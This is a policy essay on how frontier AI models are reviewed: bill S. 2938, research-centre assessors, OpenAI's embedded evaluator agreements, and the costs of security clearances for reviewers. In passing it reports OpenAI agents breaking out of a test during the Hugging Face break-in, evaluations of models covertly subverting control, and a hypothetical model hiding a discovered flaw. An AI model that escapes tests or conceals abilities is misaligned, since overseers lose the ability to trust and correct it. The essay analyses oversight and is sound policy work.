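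Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the programme needed. This could include a model's code, its training data, details of its design, the software that runs it, and its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. With the weights, the department could run the model on its own machines, strip out its safeguards and repeat any test without asking the developer. Anyone who stole the same files could do this too, and the bill has no rules for protecting the files.

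The bill does not list the developer's own safety tests among these materials, although a catch-all phrase about "other aspects" of the system probably covers them. The bill's main purpose is to have the government produce its own evidence, which officials could classify more easily than a company's.

The bill would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It counts releasing an open-source model as deployment, so it lacks the open-source exemption reported for the White House framework.

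The bill requires developers to take part and supply the materials, but their models do not have to pass. If the department found that a model could guide a terrorist through making a nerve agent, a company that had cooperated could still release the model without breaking this law. The government would have the access that the Drell panel had, but not the power that Defense Secretary Cheney had to take a missile off alert. The sponsors say the bill is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it yearly. The programme would also develop options for government control, including nationalization, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

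The department would offer "standardized and classified testing and evaluation" to estimate how likely a model is to cause various incidents. These include use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, scheming, and serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Testers may well need secret intelligence to judge what a foreign adversary could do with a model, but it is hard to see why they would need it to study the effect on jobs. The bill doesn't order officials to classify every result, but those who preferred to keep one secret could cite its wording.

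Where feasible, the programme would also arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments and blind model evaluations", with the stated aim of maintaining transparency and reliability. Reliability could improve because a second team may catch the first team's mistakes, but transparency would improve only for people allowed to read the assessments. The bill does not define a blind evaluation or specify who would choose the third parties. If the term means that graders don't know which company's model wrote an answer, blind evaluation would be a useful protection against favouritism.

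Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks tested. If that report were classified, the engineers who had to fix the model might not be able to read it, and the bill does not provide for giving them security clearances.

The U.S. Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and Congress had not enacted it by February 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

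### Research centres between the developer and the agencies

A federally funded research centre is an organisation that a university, non-profit or company runs for the government under a long-term agreement, often with cleared staff. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, are centres of this kind, so the programme in S. 2938 could use them.

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed improving the cyber review by having the Defense Department designate some of the centres that work for it as third-party assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres at the non-profits MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and have secure facilities and technical staff.

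The proposal borrows its division of roles from FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services. An outside assessor checks a service's security and writes a report, and a government agency then decides whether to authorize the service. Cloud companies usually hire and pay their own assessors, which gives the assessors a reason to please them. The federation's version would avoid this conflict. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would test.

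However, the centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The federation considers the centres' ties to the agencies in charge of the benchmark an advantage, since the staff already know the subject and the people. But these ties do little to address the federation's own objection that nobody outside can catch the NSA Director's errors. A centre that relies on the same department for most of its work may hesitate to tell the Director that the benchmark is poor, especially after the Pentagon tried to end JASON's funding.

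A centre could still catch some kinds of error. If its own staff repeated the benchmark, they might find that the first testers had marked answers wrongly or given up on the model too early. An agency would lose little by admitting these technical mistakes. The centre would find it harder to win an argument about where to set the threshold, because cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

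The federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have defence contracts. Finding the time may be harder, because if a centre took three weeks to assess a model during the order's 30-day window, the agencies would have nine days left to read its report and decide.

Under the other half of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive a model early, based on what an organization does. This would address one of the complaints about the framework without revealing any test tasks.

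### What OpenAI's assessors may see

In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements with evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between Trump and six technology companies.

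| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, versions saved during training, relevant training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, monitoring records | One training run |
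| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, researchers who can explain them | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

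Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen training run, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) also reports. The scope of a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models for bad behaviour, had not yet been agreed. Transluce and OpenAI plan about eight more weeks in early 2027 after their first six, and Transluce would then also study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

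Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI. The team will study whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty but, according to Infobae, agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

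*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rules on what Apollo may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but Apollo may explain how the gap affects its conclusion. A stricter rule applies to conversations. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from the monitor's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can publicly report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

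This is better than a silent redaction because the reader of Apollo's report would at least know that a gap existed and that the team considered it important. Developers seldom disclose that much in their system cards about the biological evidence they omit. But the developer still controls part of the evidence about its own conduct, and a reader who knew only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something could not tell whether it was trivial or serious.

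Critics focused on the assessors' access to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

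Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI supports one of the article's criticisms in a footnote to its own announcement, where it acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that, for independent experiments, assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

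thezvi points to a larger omission, which is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also notes that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, apparently over how they shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. All three criticized the new terms. Whatever the merits of the dismissals, employees who remember them may be slow to volunteer bad news to an assessor.

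The agreements still give Apollo and METR more access than outside evaluators usually get. Most testing before a release examines a finished model, but they can also examine versions saved during training and records of what the model did. If training rewarded a model for deceiving its graders, those records are a better place to look for evidence of it than the finished model.

### Where the weapons evidence goes

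The four tasks described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. None tests what a model can do with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. Government testers examine these more dangerous abilities under separate voluntary agreements, described in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

This division of work is sensible. A record of a model hiding its intentions from a grader is embarrassing to the developer and may reveal its training methods, but it does not help anyone make a pathogen. The developer's interest in secrecy is mostly commercial, and a confidentiality contract is the usual way to protect a commercial secret. But judging nuclear evidence requires classified answers, which no contract with OpenAI could entitle Apollo's staff to read.

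In practice, contract-bound reviewers also test for weapons abilities. OpenAI's description of its outside testing of GPT-5 listed evaluations of laboratory planning and offensive hacking alongside scheming and deception. For Astra, OpenAI planned to ask both government agencies and independent safety organizations to test the model's cyber abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). SecureBio did the equivalent work on Astra in biology. Developers therefore already trust private groups with hazardous evidence when none of it is classified.

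An alignment investigation can also turn up hazardous evidence by accident. The July break-in at Hugging Face was both an alignment failure and a cyberattack. To find out why OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test, reviewers from METR and Redwood Research had to read records of how the agents did it. METR's new assessment could raise the same problem if the training run it covers includes hacking tasks. OpenAI could then withhold the records on security grounds. That would sometimes be justified, but it could also deprive METR of the evidence of misbehaviour it was looking for.

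A strict division would create another problem. A model might find a serious software flaw during training and conceal it from the people watching. An alignment reviewer would see the concealment but only a redacted version of the flaw. A cleared cyber tester would later find that the model can discover such flaws, but would never read the training records. The alignment reviewer might conclude that the model hid something minor, and the cyber tester that it is a powerful but obedient tool. Only someone who read both files, or at least both reviewers' conclusions, would learn that the model can break into computers and has tried to hide what it can do.

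S. 2938 would deal with this by covering both weapons and scheming in one government programme, but that might classify much alignment evidence that outsiders could safely discuss. A narrower remedy would be for contract-bound assessors to send their full findings to a cleared government team, which could compare them with its own results. OpenAI's alignment assessors could then keep publishing, and only the comparison would need to stay secret.

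### Money, access and the right to disagree

The bill neither authorizes money for the programme nor charges developers a fee. Congress would have to fund it separately, or the Energy Department would have to divert money from other work. An underfunded programme could collect every developer's weights and still lack the staff to test the models well. Under the federation's plan, the Defense Department would pay through its contracts with the research centres, which is more practical but gives one customer a great deal of influence.

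OpenAI supplies the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests. There appear to be no public reports of what fees, if any, it pays the four groups. Goodfire's position is the most awkward. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but its main task in this programme is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which is closer to consulting than auditing. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are especially relevant to Goodfire.

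Access under S. 2938 would be the hardest to take away, because a developer would have to stop deployment or pay the fine to withdraw from the programme. Under the federation's plan, a developer could still decline the voluntary review, and the Defense Department could choose not to renew a centre's agreement. OpenAI's assessments have fixed terms, and no law requires the company to extend them. An assessor that hopes for a second contract has some reason to soften criticism in its first report. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access.

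Reviewers need enough time on site as well as the right to enter. Mother Jones reported that after the Hugging Face attack, the outside reviewers first had two days at OpenAI and eventually six. They had so many records that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Cleared reviewers would face the same volume of records and might have fewer tools, because they could use an AI agent on classified files only if officials had approved it for a classified network.

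Contract-bound reviewers are clearly freer than cleared ones to contradict a developer in public. Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. According to NPR, a METR report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development prompted calls for regulation in November. A cleared reviewer who reached an equally alarming conclusion in a classified programme would need the government's permission to publish it, and could face criminal charges for disclosing classified evidence without that permission. S. 2938 has no clause letting its third-party assessors publish even a summary, and the only reports it requires go to the developer and to Congress. A company could dispute a finding in public while the assessors had to stay silent.

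Contracts also restrict publication, sometimes with good reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors include allowing time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. This is reasonable for a working exploit or a trick that defeats a safeguard. The case for delay is weaker for a finding that training rewarded deception, because nobody can use that finding to attack a computer. Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models.

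Reviewers may also disagree. S. 2938 would allow several assessments of one model but does not specify whose view should prevail or whether Congress must be told of any dissent. Under the federation's plan, the agencies would decide, so a centre's objection might be recorded only in a classified file. OpenAI's protocols cover dispute resolution, but the four assessors have mostly separate tasks and may seldom test the same claim. Apollo and METR are the most likely to overlap, because both will look for signs that training has produced a model that works against its developers. If only one found such signs, readers would learn most from seeing both accounts and the limits on what each team could examine.

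## What clearance protects, and which reviewers it shuts out

OpenAI's outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements. Officials could also require such assessors to hold security clearances. That would make some leaks less likely, but it would exclude many of the people best able to judge the evidence.

### What a clearance adds to a contract

A developer can phone a reviewer's references and pay a firm to look for a criminal record. For a Top Secret clearance, government investigators also interview employers, neighbours and friends, and search intelligence records that no company may see. These extra checks matter most when a foreign intelligence service has already recruited the candidate, because such a person may have excellent references.

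The checks continue after the reviewer starts work. Officials used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances only every five or six years. Under continuous vetting, computers search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to events such as a clearance holder's arrest. These alerts are useful only if somebody acts on them sensibly. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported that, after contractors complained, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, was gathering more information on how officials resolve alerts.

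A cleared reviewer who leaks classified information can face up to ten years in prison per count under the main section of the Espionage Act. A developer that sues a reviewer for breach of contract can win only money and a court order. But criminal law also protects company secrets. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and that he faces up to 15 years in prison on each of seven espionage counts.

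Trade secret law punishes people who intend to help a foreign government or to let someone other than the owner profit, so it might not cover a reviewer who posted a virus protocol online to win an argument. The Espionage Act doesn't require a profit motive, but courts have generally limited it to information that the government itself keeps closely held, which would exclude most companies' test files. A clearance therefore adds few criminal penalties when the file is unclassified. Congress could cover such disclosures with a narrow law like the one on Safeguards Information at nuclear plants.

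Classified work also takes place in secure facilities, but a developer can get much of the same protection by having reviewers read the files in its own guarded room. However, no contract can provide government threat intelligence.

### Cleared people who leaked

Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. From 2022 he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with acquaintances on the chat service Discord. He carried documents out of a secure facility and photographed them at home. His superiors noticed him taking notes on intelligence in September 2022 and ordered him the next month to stop his "deep dives" into it, but they let him keep his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.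 Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists a large collection of NSA files in 2013, had also passed a background investigation for Top Secret clearance.

Clearances probably improve security despite these cases, but there is no good way to measure by how much. About four million Americans are eligible for access to classified information, and prosecutors charge only a handful with leaking in most years. However, nobody knows how many leaks go undetected, or how many more there would be if the government hired the same people without investigating them.

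Teixeira could also open many documents unrelated to his job. If his unit had enforced the need-to-know rule and checked its access logs, it would probably have stopped him sooner than a more thorough interview with his neighbours would have. Five reviewers reading one file in one monitored room would be far easier to supervise than he was, whether or not they held clearances.

### The copies on the company's network

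Giving reviewers security clearances protects only the copies of the evidence that they see. Before the reviewers arrive, a developer's staff have usually written the questions, run the model and stored its answers on the company's computers. Most of them have no clearance. Contractors may also have copies, as Deloitte did when it graded the plans in Anthropic's 2025 uplift trial.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 employees and contractors can open a hazardous file, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18.1%. Adding six outside reviewers with the same individual risk would raise it to 18.6%. If clearances halved the risk from those six, the total would fall to 18.4%. If the company instead left the reviewers uncleared and cut its own access list to 100 people, the total would fall to about 10%.

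The calculation leaves out two things that make reviewers a greater risk than one would expect from their number. A developer may gather its worst results into one packet for them and explain what each result means, so a thief would not have to search for the results. And a small non-profit may have weaker computer security than the developer whose files it receives. Requiring reviewers to read the packet on the developer's premises solves both problems better than investigating their backgrounds.

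Thieves who work for the developer don't need a reviewer's packet. The convicted Google engineer took material from his own employer. A more recent case, at OpenAI, is so far only an allegation. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a hidden audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco around 30 September. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with trying to intercept conversations there. They allege that he had no authority to enter the room, where people often discussed unpublished research and the company's dealings with government.

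The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reported that prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a later hearing they said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on bail. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. OpenAI has said it has no sign that he wrongly obtained model weights, source code or customer data.

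OpenAI's account of finding the recorder is worrying no matter who put it there. Executives also used the room where it was found to brief government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). The room had no security camera when someone installed the device, according to an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). In an accredited secure facility, by contrast, guards or locks control the door and nobody may bring in unapproved electronics. A reviewer's clearance would not protect a discussion with staff about a model's most dangerous answers if they held it in an ordinary conference room.

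One response is to vet the developers' own employees. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security to remain uneven across the industry if companies regulate themselves. They consider voluntary measures, including giving developers more access to the government's personnel vetting programmes. They also describe compulsory security standards, with inspections and penalties, which would protect best against foreign governments but cost the industry most. Either approach would protect the original file as well as the reviewer's copy.

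Ordinary clearance rules would exclude many of the engineers who design and run the tests. A background check like the FBI's for people who handle dangerous pathogens would let most foreign employees stay.

The gap is much smaller when the government creates the evidence. NNSA tested Claude on a classified system, so the rules covered every copy from the start. The tasks in the classified cyber benchmark should have similar protection. Clearances make much more sense for this kind of evidence than for a company's virology transcripts.

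### How long a clearance takes

In the last three months of 2025, DCSA took 227 days to process a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee and 156 days for a Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). These figures cover the fastest 90% of cases. A reviewer who applied on the first day of a 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 might get a Top Secret clearance more than six months after the review ended.

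The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of federal vetting, puts the investigation alone at 57 days for Top Secret cases and 44 for Secret cases by the end of March 2026, the fastest in over a decade. The much longer ClearanceJobs times also include starting a case and deciding it, and the deciding had become slower. Even a 44-day investigation is too long for a 30-day review.

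All these figures are less exact than they look. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in December 2025 that 86% of the agency processing-time figures it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by at least 20%. Most of the errors came from a calculation method that broke official guidance. GAO estimated that the fastest 90% of new Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. In February 2026, GAO also found that average times for these clearances had increased between fiscal years 2022 and 2025.

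Most of these averages omit the slowest tenth of cases, which may matter more for AI than for other fields. Investigators usually need longer for people with foreign relatives, foreign employers or long stays abroad, and many AI researchers have all three.

DCSA hopes that AI will shorten the wait. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quoted an official who described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that it then passes to a human. The delay would almost disappear if whole cases took hours, but so far only a few steps do, and the available averages for the full process are still measured in months.

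Government testers face the same queue. CISA, one of the agencies leading the cyber review, had about 250 prospective employees waiting for clearances in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Moving outside reviewers up the queue might delay the staff who are supposed to work with them.

Outsiders may also have to wait for a job offer. In its 2025 report *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI examined how quickly the US government could bring in outside specialists during an AI crisis. It found that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. It singled out three legal routes as promising, each with a drawback:

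- Agencies can borrow staff from universities and some non-profits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost, but they cannot borrow them from AI companies.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from industry, but these people may not do work that regular employees already do.
- Special appointments under a rule called Schedule A allow a wider range of work, but the outside employer cannot share the cost, and government pay is far below what AI companies offer.

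The Institute studied emergencies, such as a stolen model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Routine reviews are easier to prepare for. Officials can predict that another frontier model will arrive within months, so they can start the paperwork early.

### Who cannot apply

Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access for a specific project if it has a compelling reason and can investigate the person's last ten years. The agency may not show them anything the United States would refuse to release to their home country. For contractors' employees, this limited access goes no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data and intelligence information. A foreign reviewer with this access therefore couldn't grade a model's answers on warhead design or see the intelligence behind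 a biological threat assessment.

The United States shares classified information with some allied governments by agreement, so a British civil servant with the right British clearance may be able to read an American file. These agreements help staff at the UK AI Security Institute more than they help an Indian or Chinese researcher at a university in California.

There appears to be no published count of how many AI safety reviewers in the United States are citizens, but education data give a rough idea. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 37% of those working at American institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 38% in China, and the rest elsewhere. The share of non-citizens must be lower than the 63% who earned their first degree abroad, since many of them have been naturalized, but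 it is surely large. The Institute for Law & AI describes non-citizens only as a "significant portion" of AI experts in the country.

Citizenship is a crude test of loyalty. Requiring it would have excluded the convicted Google engineer, a Chinese national, but not Teixeira or Snowden, who were both born in the United States. The engineer charged at OpenAI is a permanent resident, according to Metz and Mekelburg's *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*, but the charge is unproven and so isn't evidence that the rule works. A better argument for the rule is that a foreign government can threaten relatives who still live under its control. But naturalized citizens may have such relatives too, and investigators consider those ties case by case.

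Some citizens are also unlikely to qualify. The Institute warns that rules on past drug use could disqualify or discourage specialists, especially around Silicon Valley. Many specialists work for AI companies and own shares or options in them, so joining the government even for a month would create a conflict of interest, and selling the shares for a short appointment is unattractive. The conflict is real, though, and a reviewer bound by contract who held the same shares would also have it.

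### Asking permission to publish

People given access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence, sign an agreement that binds them for life. They must submit anything that might draw on that intelligence for prepublication review, and officials decide what must be removed. A person with an ordinary Secret clearance also promises lifelong secrecy but doesn't always have to submit drafts. The duty to submit drafts would probably apply to a reviewer who needed NSA or CIA intelligence to judge a model.

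The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement in 1980. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the court still let the government take his profits. Five former officials later challenged the review system as too vague and too slow, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2021.

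The difficulty for an academic is knowing what to submit for prepublication review. A computer scientist who spends two weeks reading classified cyber tests may publish papers on closely related methods for the next 20 years. If she later thinks of a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, she may not be able to tell whether the idea came from the classified file. The safe choice is to submit the paper and wait, perhaps missing a conference deadline. Her co-authors and doctoral students would have to wait too, although they never agreed to the review. She might also have to stay silent when a colleague publishes a claim that she knows from the file to be wrong.

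The duty doesn't deter everyone. Members of JASON have combined secret work with university careers for decades. Most were already established when they joined, and many studied physics problems outside their own daily research. A 29-year-old AI researcher has much more to lose if they need publications to get a permanent post and their research is on the same subject as the secrets.

### From 100 reviewers to four

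Suppose the United States has 100 people qualified to judge a safety case, and the evidence for a new model's 30-day review is Top Secret. The shares in this table are invented, and the counts are rounded.

| Condition | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified by skill | Starting number | 100 |
| US citizen | 55 in 100 | 55 |
| Willing to accept prepublication review | 3 in 4 | 41 |
| No disqualifying financial tie to a developer | 9 in 10 | 37 |
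| Likely to pass the investigation | 9 in 10 | 33 |
| Already cleared at Top Secret | 6 of the 33 | 6 |
| Free to start this month | 2 in 3 | 4 |

Only four people could start in time. If the same evidence were unclassified and the developer accepted reviewers bound by contract, 90 people would pass the financial test, and 60 of them would be available.

The citizenship assumption has little effect on the 30-day result, which depends mainly on how many people the government has already cleared. If 75 of the 100 were citizens, about 45 would satisfy every condition down to the investigation, but the same six would already have clearances and the same four would start. Citizenship matters more when there is time to prepare. If the government could clear people instantly, 22 reviewers could start with 55 citizens in the pool, and 30 with 75.

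Four people may be enough, since the Drell panel had three. But they would need the right expertise, and a file that covers virology, chemistry, fine-tuning and statistics could easily need a specialist whom none of them can replace. The developer's critics would also have fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

### Who can take a clearance away

A cleared reviewer needs the government's permission to keep working. In 1949, a committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. After a closed hearing, a three-member board found that he was loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his attitude to the hydrogen bomb.

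On 29 June 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission voted 4 to 1 against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority based the decision on his character and associations, and denied that his advice on the hydrogen bomb was a reason. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

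In April 2025 President Trump used a similar power against Chris Krebs, the first director of CISA. Trump had dismissed him in 2020 after Krebs publicly defended the security of that year's presidential election. In a memorandum, Trump revoked any clearance Krebs held, ordered an investigation of him and suspended clearances held by people at organizations associated with him, explicitly including his employer, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne. Krebs resigned from SentinelOne within days so he could fight the government without involving the company.

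SentinelOne had fewer than ten employees with clearances and expected their suspension to have little effect on its business. But a small company that did only classified AI testing might have to close if one employee angered the White House and it suspended everyone's clearances.

The courts offer limited help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that clearance decisions belong mainly to the executive branch, and judges since then have rarely questioned the merits of individual decisions. In 2025, federal district judges did block orders suspending clearances at several law firms, finding that the president was retaliating against the firms for their clients and past work, but the government appealed. Even a reviewer who won such a case would probably win too late to take part in the 30-day review.

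Most people who lose a clearance lose it over debts, drugs, crime or dishonesty, not politics. For AI, the danger of political retaliation is concentrated in the few reviews that powerful people care about. A reviewer might find that a favoured company's model is unsafe, or that an Anthropic model is safe while the company is in a dispute with the administration. An official who disliked the finding could influence the next reviewer without revoking anyone's clearance, because that reviewer would already have read that Krebs lost his.

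Reviewers bound by contract who lose one developer's business can look for work with its competitors. But only the government grants clearances, so a reviewer who loses theirs has to leave every classified project they work on.

### Faster ways to clear outsiders

An agency can grant an interim clearance after preliminary checks and let someone start while the full investigation continues. A Homeland Security Newswire article by a former intelligence official describes slow vetting as a security problem in itself, because important posts cannot stay empty for six or seven months. The Institute for Law & AI recommends using interim clearances more. In the invented example, suppose the evidence were only Secret and nine of the 27 suitable but uncleared people received interim clearances in time. If two-thirds of those nine were free to start, the panel would grow from four to ten.

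The risk of an interim clearance is that officials later discover something that would have disqualified the reviewer. They can end the reviewer's access, but they cannot erase what the reviewer has already learned, such as a virus protocol. Interim clearances therefore suit information that soon stops being dangerous, such as an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker will repair next month. They are a poor fit for nuclear evidence, and in industry an interim Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data.

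Temporary access can also last longer than the reason for it. The same article cites a report by the news organization MS Now that an aide worked at the White House for more than a year without completing the normal process, which she declined several times to start. She has since received a clearance. An agency could prevent this in AI reviews by making all interim access expire when the review ends.

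One-time access is even narrower. In 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives temporary clearances so that it could brief them on cyberattacks against their companies. Judge Warren proposed something similar in the *Progressive* case. A statistician could use a single day in a secure facility to check whether testers had marked 40 answers consistently. She could not review a whole safety case that way, because reviewers need to come back with new questions after reading the first replies. She would also have to accept lifelong secrecy for one day's work, so the academics who refuse a full clearance might refuse this as well.

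The Institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would clear specialists from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Working in their ordinary jobs between call-ups would keep their skills current. If 24 of the 33 suitable people in the example joined, including the six who already have clearances, 16 could start immediately.

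Of the three remedies, a reserve is the best for speed. It would work better if agencies accepted each other's clearances without delay. The Performance Accountability Council reports that a new rule has removed one cause of delay by letting agencies accept clearances even when some records are incomplete. The government would have to pay for years of vetting and exercises, though a version that kept cleared experts on retainer would cost less. A reserve that belonged to a single agency would also be easy for that agency to punish. Splitting its funding between two departments and giving members fixed terms would make this harder, but a president could still revoke a member's clearance.

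None of these remedies changes the citizenship rule. The Institute would make it possible for a wider range of Americans to see classified files, but the 45 non-citizens in the example would still be excluded. They could examine the model's dangerous answers only if officials kept those answers unclassified, or if an agency found a compelling reason to give them access one project at a time.
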